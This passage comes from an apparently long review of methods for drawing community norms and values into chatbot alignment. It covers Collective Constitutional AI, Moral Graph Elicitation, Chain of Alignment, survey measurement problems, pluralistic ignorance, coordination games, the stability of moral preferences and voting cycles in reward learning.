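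The pilots show that people can produce usable dimensions without a researcher's list, given enough training. In an early trial, participants labelled passages "summary" and "introduction", which describe the text but not its values. Even with better training, some found it hard to name a dimension without taking a position on it. One participant said that the value becomes apparent to them through where people stand on a dimension. A developer would also need to know those positions before training a model, and the dimensions don't include them.

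*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) proposes a similar order of work for software that transcribes speech, in which a community defines what counts as correct before anyone builds datasets or metrics. It also notes that a community may prefer that a system not recognise or record some speech at all, for reasons of privacy, cultural protocol or resistance to surveillance. The other methods could easily miss this preference if researchers ask only what a good answer looks like.

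### Writing principles and voting on them

CALMA's discussions suit a dozen people. To consult a larger public, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) replaced discussion with voting in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The researchers, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and left out people who had never heard of generative AI.

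Participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's principles. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything a constitution could not achieve, which left 275 statements. One of the removed statements said the AI should report illegal activity, which the chatbot could not do.

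The researchers did not simply keep the most popular statements, because a large majority could then outvote everyone else. Polis sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied together the estimated shares of each group that agreed with it:

group-aware consensus = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B).

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. If 98% of A and 65% of B support a statement, it has 87% support overall but a consensus score of only 0.64. A statement with 86% support in both groups is slightly less popular overall but scores 0.74. The researchers' cut-off was 0.723, so they would include only the second statement.

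The rule protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. It also becomes stricter as groups are added. With 86% support in each of three groups, a statement would score 0.64 and fail. Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off, which had no democratic basis, so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, making the two easier to compare. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts that they then combined similar statements and reworded them as instructions ("Choose the response that is most respectful"), producing a constitution of 75 principles.

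About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. Voters mostly agreed with each other, with a median consensus score of 0.70 per statement. This agreement is limited to the 275 statements and may partly reflect how general many of them were.

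Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The table compares the results. The last two rows are Elo ratings, which come from people choosing between two models' replies.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
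| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Using the public's principles did not measurably reduce the model's ability or helpfulness. The harmlessness result is ambiguous because the paper calls the same scores "harmlessness" in its text and "harmfulness" in its results table. If the scores measure harmlessness, the model with Anthropic's constitution did slightly better. The difference is small either way, since a 22-point gap means raters would prefer the higher-rated model in about 53% of comparisons.

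The clearest gain was on BBQ, a test of stereotyping that asks questions about a situation without giving enough information to answer them, then checks whether the model relies on a social bias. The public model was less biased in all nine areas tested, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The disability result is consistent with the public's principle on disability, but comparing one pair of models can't show which principle caused it. The researchers did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution.

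On questions from American opinion polls, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, than the other model's. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public model refusing more often to give opinions. People had asked for an impartial chatbot, which would not answer polls as they do. The public model was more willing to address disputed facts. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model declined to answer. Comparing a model's opinions with a community's therefore can't establish whether the model behaves as the community wants.

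### What companies and governments have done since

OpenAI has also consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the Spec. OpenAI changed parts of it in response to the disagreements.

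The Spec guides OpenAI's actual products, so this is more than an experiment, but it still leaves a good deal of power with the company. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on the two fields, concludes that large AI companies have explored democratic input without meaningfully adopting it. It lists difficulties from Democratic Inputs to AI, an earlier programme that OpenAI funded: public opinion shifted often, the selection of participants introduced bias, and opinions on polarising issues were hard to combine.

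Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, suggest a way to deal with the last of these difficulties. They consider a national model for Denmark, with a constitution that the public revises repeatedly. Under Huang and colleagues' method, a statement that one group rejects simply disappears. In the Danish proposal, each provision would carry one of three labels:

- **Settled:** people agree after deliberation, or the provision protects human rights.
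- **Contested:** an identifiable group still disagrees after informed discussion, and the dispute is about values and not facts. The constitution then prints the minority's wording beside the majority's, with the same standing.
- **Underdetermined:** the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for example because different countries' laws conflict.

Keeping minority wording would make it possible to check whether the same people lose at every revision. It would also give a later majority a text to adopt, as a court's dissenting opinions sometimes do. But the proposal leaves whoever trains or deploys a model to decide how it should handle a contested question. The model might present both views, follow the majority by default or pass the question to a person.

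Beltoft and colleagues have tested the procedure only in a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three-quarters of the seats on the deciding committee went to those acting in good faith. The result depends heavily on that condition, and a real process would need some way to meet it. The researchers also ask designers to state how much power participants have, because consulting people without any obligation to act on their answers is different from giving them control. By that standard, the surveys and votes described so far were consultations.

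### Comparing values

Statements that win broad support can be too vague to guide a model. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) cites statements from the Polis process such as "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun." Two people can both vote for the first yet want opposite behaviour from the model. In the paper's method, Moral Graph Elicitation, participants explain in an interview what they care about in a specific situation and then compare the resulting values.

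Some researchers use "value" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean a criterion that people apply when they choose and that matters to them for its own sake. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, wanting a place that allows an intimate conversation expresses a value, while needing it to be open is only a practical condition. An interview should therefore uncover what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. The result goes on a *values card*, which has a title and a short list of things to attend to.

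The trial involved 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three divisive prompts: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. OpenAI's GPT-4 then interviewed participants about how a chatbot should respond to the prompt they had chosen.

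One participant began by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. The chatbot asked about a hard decision the participant had made herself. She recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant, was frightened, and was more concerned about herself than about others. She said she now considers other people's feelings and looks to the Bible for guidance. GPT-4 summarized this in a card called "Religious Adherence", with an instruction for the chatbot to help users keep to their religious beliefs.

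She agreed, but only for Christians, because she could not encourage anyone to follow what she considered a false religion. The chatbot explained that the card concerned only its dealings with her and asked again. She repeated her condition, and the chatbot thanked her and ended the interview. The card refers to "the user's religious beliefs" in general, so it omits her condition. The interview drew out much more than her opening slogan, but the interviewer, like STELA's note-takers, recorded a broader view than she had expressed.

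After merging cards that expressed the same value, the researchers asked participants which values were wiser. GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. A value counts as wiser here if it clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with something else that matters. In the homework case, participants judged igniting a child's curiosity wiser than instilling discipline, since both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity achieves it better. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, which is a different good.

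Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one and labelled it with the context, such as advising someone in distress. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the leading values, they used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. A value ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other values that rank highly. If some participants judge A wiser than B and others judge D wiser than A, the support for A over B also counts towards D.

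This gives people with relevant experience a chance to influence the result without anyone appointing them as experts. The researchers identified 60 interviews in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these interviews was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The finding is encouraging but rests on one value and one prompt.

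Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place on the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis consultations, each with 300 people, and participants rated these lower on every question about legitimacy. Some of the difference may come from the interview itself, since people might enjoy fifteen minutes with an attentive interviewer whatever happened to their answers afterwards.

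The stories are a more serious concern. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants might have agreed because the story was well told. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much this swayed people. Reversing the stories, so that a character moves from curiosity to discipline, would help measure the effect.

The method is also of limited use for finding norms, because its interviewer treats rules and norms as starting points and asks for the personal value behind them. A clinic that used it would learn why a patient wants relatives at a consultation, but not whether patients expect one another to bring them.

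### Separating goals from the rules that serve them

In the methods above, people who judge a reply or propose a rule are often also predicting its effects. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, give the example of Alice, who compares replies to a user in a health crisis. She prefers whichever she thinks will improve the user's chance of survival, but she has no medical training and may be wrong. Her choice mixes what she wants with what she believes will happen. If *j* stands for each of her objectives, her support for a reply is roughly

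Σⱼ (how much she wants *j*) × (how much she thinks the reply changes the chance of *j*).

Suppose Alice and Ben both want only that the user stays safe, and give that objective a weight of 1. Alice thinks that opening with a list of emergency numbers raises the chance of this by 0.3. Ben thinks it will feel like a brush-off and lower the chance by 0.2. Multiplying the weight by the expected change gives support for the reply of +0.3 from Alice and −0.2 from Ben, which looks like a clash of values although they want the same thing. Konya and colleagues ask the public only for the weights and take the expected changes from experts. If the experts estimate a change of +0.1, Alice and Ben's shared objective counts in favour of the reply.

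One study covered three kinds of mental-health question: requests for general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. About 300 Americans discussed online which outcomes a chatbot should bring about or avoid and which values should constrain it. GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements that had support across demographic groups, and seven mental-health experts revised them. About 300 other people then voted on the objectives. The researchers kept an objective if it had over 75% support overall and over 66% in every demographic group. The final sets of objectives had 96–98% support, and at least 92% in every group the researchers examined.

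The experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of question. One objective was to keep users from forming a clinically inaccurate view of mental health, so the experts wrote a rule against promising that a recommendation "will" relieve a symptom. Another was to keep high-risk users from acting impulsively, so they wrote a rule against unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as telling someone to leave a partner.

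The researchers weighted each rule by the share of experts who thought it would help achieve an objective minus the share who thought it would hurt, averaged over the objectives. A language model, GPT-4o, scored how well a reply followed each rule, from −1 to 1, and the researchers took the weighted average of these scores. A reply that fully follows a rule of weight 0.6 and fully breaks one of weight 0.2 would score (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5.

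On 65 replies, these scores correlated at 0.84 with experts' own judgments of how well the replies served the objectives. Given one good reply and one bad one, the scores would rank the good one higher about 96% of the time. Removing the experts' weights barely changed the correlation, which fell to 0.83. The rules are therefore a promising substitute for having experts read every reply, although the sample was small and the experts judged likely effects rather than observing what happened to users.

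Konya and colleagues compare this near-unanimous support with 76% support for a mental-health policy from an earlier process, and suggest that separating goals from predictions revealed more common ground. The objectives may also be easier to accept because they leave the difficult choices to the rules. Almost everyone wants a user to gain "a better understanding of the issue", but people may disagree about whether a rule should put understanding ahead of reassurance. That choice depends partly on values, and the experts would be making it on the public's behalf.

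The case for this division of labour is strong where lay predictions are unreliable and mistakes are dangerous, but weaker where the community knows the likely effects better than the professionals do. Members of an eating-disorder support group, for example, have good reason to trust their own experience of what a calorie target does to them, and should probably have a say in the rules too.

### What a trainer can do with the results

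All five methods need further decisions before their output can train a model.

| Method | What it yields | How a trainer can use it | What remains to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| STELA | 38 rules with participants' reasons | As instructions for annotators or as principles in a constitution | Which rule prevails when two conflict |
| CALMA | Axes with definitions and examples | To tell annotators or a model judge what to score, and to build preference pairs | Which position on each axis the community prefers |
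| Collective Constitutional AI | Public statements with votes, reworded as principles | As a constitution, possibly giving more weight to principles with more support | How to trade principles off against each other |
| Moral Graph Elicitation | A graph of values, linked by judgments of which is wiser in a context | To look up the leading value for a context and have annotators or a model judge rate replies by it | What to do where the graph gives no ranking or runs in a circle |
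| Chain of Alignment | Public objectives, expert rules and a score for each reply | As a reward in training, a filter on replies or a check before release | How rules interact, and whether they comply with the law |

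## Why do the answers not settle what the community's norms are?

A clinic that used one of these methods would have a list of rules or values, but the list could be wrong about what its patients expect of one another. Researchers can introduce errors when they recruit people, word the questions, interpret the answers or combine them, and a larger sample corrects very few of these errors.

### Who takes part

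Suppose a clinic uses an online form to ask its 1,000 patients whether relatives should normally join a consultation. Of these patients, 400 think they should and 600 do not. Most of the 400 are older people who dislike online forms, so only 10% of the 400 reply, compared with 30% of the 600. The clinic receives 40 answers in favour and 180 against. It concludes that 18% of patients want relatives present, when the true figure is 40%. A clinic ten times the size would get the same wrong percentage, but the result would look more precise.

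Studies of AI often recruit participants in ways that make this error more likely. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a survey about the extra work of making AI tools usable, advertised on social media and through university and professional networks in four African countries. It accepted only people who had already used a conversational AI tool. Only 12 people from Ghana and 54 from Senegal took part, so the researchers dropped both countries and analysed responses from 411 people in Kenya and Nigeria. PRISM, a collection of feedback on chatbots from 1,500 people, has a broader sample than most, but *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that its participants were English-speaking crowdworkers and that only one African country was represented. Open websites where volunteers compare models may instead favour researchers, AI enthusiasts and people in industrialised nations, according to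 *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

People who do attend may stay silent. Soni and colleagues warn that group discussions can reproduce the wider society's power relations, and they suggest holding smaller sessions for people with particular experiences and inviting advocates to speak for marginalised members. Advocates can help, but an advocate is someone willing to speak and may not share the situation of the people affected. A patient who hides an HIV diagnosis from her family may have more at stake in a rule about disclosure than anyone on the clinic's patient panel, and more reason to stay away from a meeting about it.

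The best remedy is to start from the people who will use the model or live with its effects. For their history tutor, Soni and colleagues would recruit teachers and students, including teachers in poorly funded schools. A clinic could draw names at random from its patient list, telephone those who don't reply, and use its records to give more weight to under-represented groups. Weighting by age would correct most of the error in the example, because age explains who replied. Weighting would not help if patients didn't reply for a reason missing from the records, such as fear of their relatives.

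### What researchers ask

People agree more easily on principles than on what the principles require. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which co-organised the public constitution for Anthropic's model, has also helped groups write constitutions for their own chatbots. CIP's *Community Models* reports that groups found it easy to agree on "be fair" but much harder to say how a fair chatbot would behave. This may help explain why the mental-health objectives of Konya and colleagues won almost unanimous support. Researchers therefore need to ask about specific cases too, and claim agreement only at the level of detail that people saw.

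Open questions have a different weakness, which is that people mention what is on their minds and leave out what they take for granted. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* notes that someone who asks for "factual" content may not reject interpretation. It adds that differences between men and women, or between regions, might disappear if researchers asked everyone about the same features directly.

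A direct question can also measure something other than a norm. Many surveys ask whether a pre-school child suffers when the mother works. Agreement might reflect a norm against working mothers, but Görges and Nosenzo (2020) point out in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics* that it might instead reflect a shortage of good childcare. East and West Germans could therefore give different answers even if they approved of working mothers equally. Asking a few respondents to explain their answers would help to distinguish between these explanations.

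Translating the questions adds to the uncertainty. "Appropriate" can mean polite, lawful or medically suitable, and a translator may have to choose one of these. Researchers usually check a translation by having a second translator put it back into the original language, then asking a few speakers of the new language what they think the question means. The STELA focus groups and PRISM avoided the problem by recruiting English speakers, but this excludes patients who need an interpreter.

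Even a perfect translation does not guarantee that a survey scale works the same way in two cultures. Researchers often assume that

answer = *a* + *b* × strength of the value,

where *a* is a group's starting point on the scale and *b* is how far its answers rise as the value gets stronger. Suppose patients at two clinics value privacy equally, at 3, and *b* is 1 for both. If *a* is 1 at the first clinic and 0.5 at the second, where people avoid high scores, the average answers are 4 and 3.5. The second clinic's patients seem to care less about privacy, but they only use the scale differently.

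Survey researchers call the required sameness *measurement invariance* and distinguish three levels. Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together in each group. Metric invariance means that *b* is also equal, and scalar invariance means that *a* is equal too. Comparing averages normally requires all three. A 2016 study by Alemán and Woods, described in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), found that value scales from the World Values Survey lacked even the first two outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Much of the evidence that models lean towards Western values comes from comparing them with countries on such scales. The Portrait Value Questionnaire, which describes a fictional person and asks how far respondents identify with them, has done better, reaching metric invariance in European surveys.

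Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Christian Welzel, co-creator of the map on which researchers have placed models, rejects strict invariance as a requirement, while Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring it distorts conclusions. Sokolov found that only the questions on personal choice in Welzel's own index of emancipative values were comparable across countries. *GYROval* also cites a comparison of 29 questionnaires in which response bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation in people's answers. The problem is smaller for a single clinic if its patients use the scale in the same way. A developer who wants to know whether two communities differ should compare their judgments of the same concrete replies before relying on a difference between their average answers.

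### What people think, and what they think others think

Honest answers to a well-worded question can still mislead a developer who wants to know about a norm if the answers give personal opinions. Suppose a clinic asks 100 patients about telling friends that one is seeing a counsellor for depression.

| | Think most others approve | Think most others disapprove | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privately approve | 15 | 45 | 60 |
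| Privately disapprove | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Suppose an opinion survey finds that 60% of a community approve of counselling, while a survey about other people's views finds that 75% expect disapproval. If only those who approve and also expect approval talk about their own counselling, at most 15 in 100 people ever do, and the silence of the rest makes the mistaken expectation of disapproval look correct. This is an example of pluralistic ignorance. A chatbot trained on the opinions would encourage patients to be open, while one trained on the expectations would advise discretion.

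A milder version of the same mistake occurs in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly make the final decision on whether their wives take a job. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 men from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for guessing accurately how many in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

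Next, they told half of the men the true number. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had not heard the number, 23% chose the service, and hearing it raised the share by 9 percentage points. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives. The study was too small to detect a change in how many wives were employed.

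The misperception was widespread but not very large. Men who supported women's work underestimated the share of supporters by an average of 6.7 percentage points, and men who opposed it underestimated that share by 11, so the average guess was still close to 80%. Görges and Nosenzo overstate the result when they call it a widely held belief that society condemns women's employment. The effect of the correction suggests that even a modest error about other people's views can hold people back.

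Bursztyn and colleagues also checked whether the men had just given the answer they thought respectable. In a national survey of about 1,500 men, 82% agreed with the statement when asked directly. Other respondents received a list of policies and reported only how many they supported. A random half of this group had women's right to work added to their list, so the difference between the two halves' averages gives the share who support it without revealing anyone's answer. That share was 80%, so there was little sign of dishonesty. Wording mattered more, because *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports that students in Riyadh also underestimated support when asked the same questions, but that questions about the effect of women's work on the family gave markedly different patterns.

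To detect pluralistic ignorance, researchers have to ask people both what they think and what they expect others to think. A clinic with both sets of answers could have its chatbot tell a worried patient that most patients there approve of talking about counselling, even though few realise it.

### Paying people to match one another

When asked what others think, many people will just give their own view, because guessing takes effort. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced a widely used solution. Respondents read about a situation and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The researchers pick one action at random and pay a bonus, $5 or $10 in the original study, to everyone whose rating of it matches the most common one. The bonus does not depend on respondents' own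 opinions, so they do best to give the judgment they expect others to recognise.

The original study asked 199 people about someone dividing $10 with a stranger. In one version, this person starts with all the money and can give some away. In the other, both start with $5, and the person can give money or take it. The table shows average ratings for some final divisions, on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

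| Decider keeps / stranger gets | Decider starts with $10 | Each starts with $5 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 / $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8 / $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6 / $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 / $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Leaving the stranger with $2 is rated worse if it means taking $3 than if it means giving $2. An equal split is rated best in both versions, so researchers who asked only for the best action would have missed this difference. Krupka and Weber then used the ratings to predict what other people would do with real money. In their model, the appeal of an action is the value of the money it brings plus γ × its rating, where γ is how much the person cares about the norm. They estimated that people would give up roughly $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately.

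The method also works with questions about AI. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated ways of dividing £10 and earned £0.50 for matching the most common rating. Either a person or a language model acting for a person chose how to divide the money. A clinic could ask patients to rate possible chatbot replies in the same way, such as giving a prognosis at once or first asking who the patient would like present.

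It may also matter less who answers. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) found that deciders, recipients and people with no stake gave similar ratings of how money should be divided. This suggests that people can sometimes report a norm accurately even when it doesn't affect them. But almost everyone has had to share money, whereas people who have never had a stigmatised illness may not know what those who have it expect of one another.

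The method recovers a perceived norm, graded by how strongly people would approve or disapprove, but it cannot recover private opinion. In the counselling example, most patients would try to win the bonus by rating openness as inappropriate, and their ratings would not reveal that 60% approve of it.

The method is also weak where no clear norm exists, because respondents still want the bonus and will try to match each other's answers by choosing whatever stands out. Görges and Nosenzo describe an experiment that attached smiley faces of different sizes to the rating scale. The faces barely affected ratings when there was a clear norm, but people picked the rating with the conspicuous face more often when there was none. A legal limit could have a similar effect if everyone rates what is lawful as appropriate. A developer therefore has the most reason to distrust the result when it is unclear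 whether a norm exists.

Averages can also hide disagreement within a community. Researchers in rural Kenya found that villagers on the whole considered it appropriate to share most of one's wealth, but the ratings varied widely. When the researchers grouped similar answers, they found one set of people who supported sharing and another who thought it appropriate to accumulate wealth. The supporters of sharing were older and poorer. A chatbot that gave everyone advice based on the average would have been wrong about the second group.

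Görges and Nosenzo recommend *opinion matching* when researchers doubt that a clear norm exists or suspect pluralistic ignorance. One group gives its own opinions without a bonus, and then the same or another group earns money for guessing the most common opinion. This measures opinions and expectations separately and removes the incentive to coordinate on an irrelevant cue such as a smiley face. Its weakness is that the first step doesn't reward honesty. If people give respectable answers instead of their real opinions, good guessers will predict the respectable answers.

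### Whether the answers last

Even people who answer honestly may answer the same question differently a few days later. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of its two studies, 82 people made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared repeatedly, with changes to which patient was on which side and to the order of the details.

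Where nearly everybody agreed, people repeated their own usual choice about 99% of the time. On the controversial pairs in both studies, they chose differently 10–18% of the time. In one of these pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and supported an elderly relative. Patient B would gain 20 years but had waited three and supported nobody. Participants chose A 53% of the time and made their own usual choice 86% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin all 20 times the pair was shown would make their own usual choice about 59% of the time, so people were far from random. They also weren't just clicking the wrong button, because the survey asked them to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time.

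Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions, giving them eight facts about each patient. On average, people changed their answers to the same pair of patients 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Other researchers had found similar instability in dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, where 8–20% of participants changed their minds.

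Some of this change may be legitimate. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session to see which facts they relied on. People whose answers were steady tended to rely on fewer facts over time. They might have been tired or have worked out what mattered to them, and the choices alone cannot show which. Another 153 people were unsteady both in their answers and in the weight they gave to each fact. A separate model trained to predict each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for these people than for the steadiest group.

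Only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the study's attention checks completed all five sessions, and those who stayed may have been unusually patient. All the participants were also making hypothetical choices of their own, and people may answer more consistently when they report a norm, since they only have to remember what others expect.

When members change their answers, the changes partly cancel out across the group, but a narrow majority can still disappear. If 53 of 100 members favour an option and each has a 15% chance of switching before the next survey, there is nearly a one in four chance that fewer than 50 will favour it in that survey. Developers can best address this by repeating some questions a few weeks later and asking members for their reasons. They should treat a narrow majority on a hard case as disagreement rather than a norm.

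### Whether participants know enough about AI

People can know their community well and still not know what to ask of a chatbot. In the MIT master's thesis *Empowering Community-Driven Determination of Values for Language Models*, Raman (2024) argues that unfamiliarity with AI affects how people engage and what they can contribute. For example, someone who has never seen a chatbot invent a reference may not think to ask that chatbots admit uncertainty.

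Raman's proposed remedy is to teach participants about the technology through examples from their own setting. Her thesis developed the familiarisation step used in CALMA. Participants' labels improved with better training, but the pilot did not compare trained and untrained participants. Training might also teach people to give the sort of answer researchers hope for. Soni and colleagues say researchers should test whether participants understand the task before relying on their answers.

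Recruiting only people who already use AI would avoid the training but bring back the sampling error. Enthusiasm is also an unreliable guide to what people need. The groups in CIP's project were keen to write constitutions but made little continued use of the resulting chatbots. CIP notes that most people use AI alone, and that a community's chatbot loses its appeal if it feels less useful than ChatGPT. Letting people try a model and then revise their requests would probably teach them and the researchers more than a longer introduction would.

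### Turning talk into rules

Researchers use their own judgment when they turn a conversation into rules. In STELA, the two researchers who wrote the rules kept everything that either had found, which improves coverage. If each would notice 80% of the concerns in a discussion, and they miss things independently, together they would notice 96%. Keeping only what both had found would preserve 64% of the concerns. But keeping everything also keeps rules based on one researcher's misreading, unless the other researcher or the outside experts object.

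Merging similar rules from different communities has a comparable drawback. It produces a shorter list and shows which concerns are common, but it can hide differences between communities, and the result may not match any group's priorities. Rules about being considerate made up 19% of the women's groups' rules, none of the Latino groups' and 13% of the merged set. Rules about being helpful made up 10% of the women's groups' rules, 27% of the Southeast Asian groups' and 19% of the merged set. The percentages for each community come from only 21 to 30 classifications, and the groups discussed different conversations, so these figures don't measure each community's values precisely.

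The wording of rules also gets distorted, as happened with the women's rule about assumptions. A rule against assuming that patients want relatives present could become a rule against mentioning relatives, which would fail patients who expect to be asked whether they want them there.

In addition to the expert review that Bergman and colleagues used, developers could record which community each rule came from and return the final wording to the participants. They could also keep local exceptions next to a merged rule. This would make the rule set longer and conflicts more visible, but somebody has to resolve those conflicts anyway.

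### When majorities go in a circle

Even if people's answers are stable and perfectly recorded, they may not combine into one ranking. Suppose a clinic has three equally large groups of patients, and each group ranks directness (D), family involvement (F) and privacy (P) as priorities for a chatbot that discusses serious diagnoses.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | D | F | P |
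| Group 2 | F | P | D |
| Group 3 | P | D | F |

Directness beats family involvement by two to one, because groups 1 and 3 prefer it. Family involvement beats privacy by the same margin, with the support of groups 1 and 2. But privacy beats directness, with the support of groups 2 and 3. Whichever priority the clinic puts first, two-thirds of its patients would prefer a particular alternative. Voting in rounds hides this problem by producing a winner, but whoever sets the order decides which priority wins. If directness faces family involvement first and the winner faces privacy, privacy wins, but if family involvement faces privacy first and the winner faces directness, directness wins.

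Training on preference pairs does not solve this. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer a single score, and scores cannot represent a cycle in which the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. The best fit gives all three priorities equal scores and predicts an even split on every pair, although each real split is two to one.

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual rankings, generalises the problem. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of turning every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking can meet three modest conditions: respecting unanimous preferences, ranking any two options only by how people rank those two, and not simply following one person. A single rule set therefore cannot be a neutral record of what a diverse community wants. *Open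 Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that training acts as a hidden voting rule because it compresses differing judgments into one reward or one model.

How often circles occur is less clear. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that, under general preferences, a circle becomes almost certain as the annotator pool grows. But the chance also depends on the number of options, and with three options and every ranking equally likely, it settles at about 9% in a large group. Members of a real community also tend to agree more than they would if their rankings were random, so a clinic choosing among a few priorities may never encounter a circle.

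*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a method for training reward models that violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than the standard method and accepts data containing circular preferences. But no algorithm can satisfy every majority in the clinic's case, because any ranking of the three priorities contradicts at least one majority. The clinic could instead give each group its own rules, or have the chatbot ask each patient which priority comes first.

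### Does deliberation form values?

Defenders of deliberation can reply that much of this criticism wrongly assumes people already have settled views of how a chatbot should behave. On this account, most people have no such views for a survey to reveal. They form their values by discussing cases and hearing other people's reasons, so their earlier answers were, unsurprisingly, unstable or contradictory. Bergman and colleagues expect discussion to improve people's understanding of their own preferences, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that preferences often take shape while people decide.

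Discussion might even remove a circle. If group 3 heard why others value family support and changed its ranking to P-F-D, family involvement would beat both alternatives by two to one.

If discussion does form values, people's answers should be steadier after it than before, and separate groups from the same community should usually reach similar conclusions. If the groups don't, the outcome depends on who happened to take part. STELA collected some of the evidence needed to check this by having participants give ratings before and after discussion, with the second ratings hidden from other members. But Bergman and colleagues do not report how far the ratings moved, and they did not ask participants again weeks later.

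The kidney studies offer an indirect test, because participants had many chances to reflect, though not to talk. The people who came to rely on fewer facts may have been forming a view. But the 153 unsteady participants showed no sign of becoming steadier, so reflection alone is evidently not enough to settle everyone's views. People who took longer over a choice were also slightly less consistent, perhaps because they found the choice harder.

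The Saudi research suggests that discussion also reveals views that people already hold. Men who often discussed women's employment with friends and relatives misjudged others' views only very slightly, while men who rarely discussed it were very far off. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that pluralistic ignorance depends on people not discussing their views.

The reply is therefore plausible but largely untested for chatbots. It also creates a problem, because if twelve patients form a new view during an afternoon's discussion, the clinic's other patients have not formed it with them. The clinic could put the result to a vote of other patients, as Konya and colleagues did with their objectives, and could also ask whether patients now expect one another to follow the rule. If they don't, the clinic has a recommendation from twelve well-informed patients but not a community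 norm.

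## Can norms be learned from what a community accepts?

Members of an online forum routinely judge each other's replies without a researcher asking them to. They upvote or answer some and ignore others, and moderators remove posts that break the rules. An acceptance signal is behaviour that researchers take as a sign of approval, such as an upvote, a reply or a moderator's decision to leave a post up. If these signals reveal a community's norms, developers could train a model on them and avoid many of the errors that come with surveys and focus groups.

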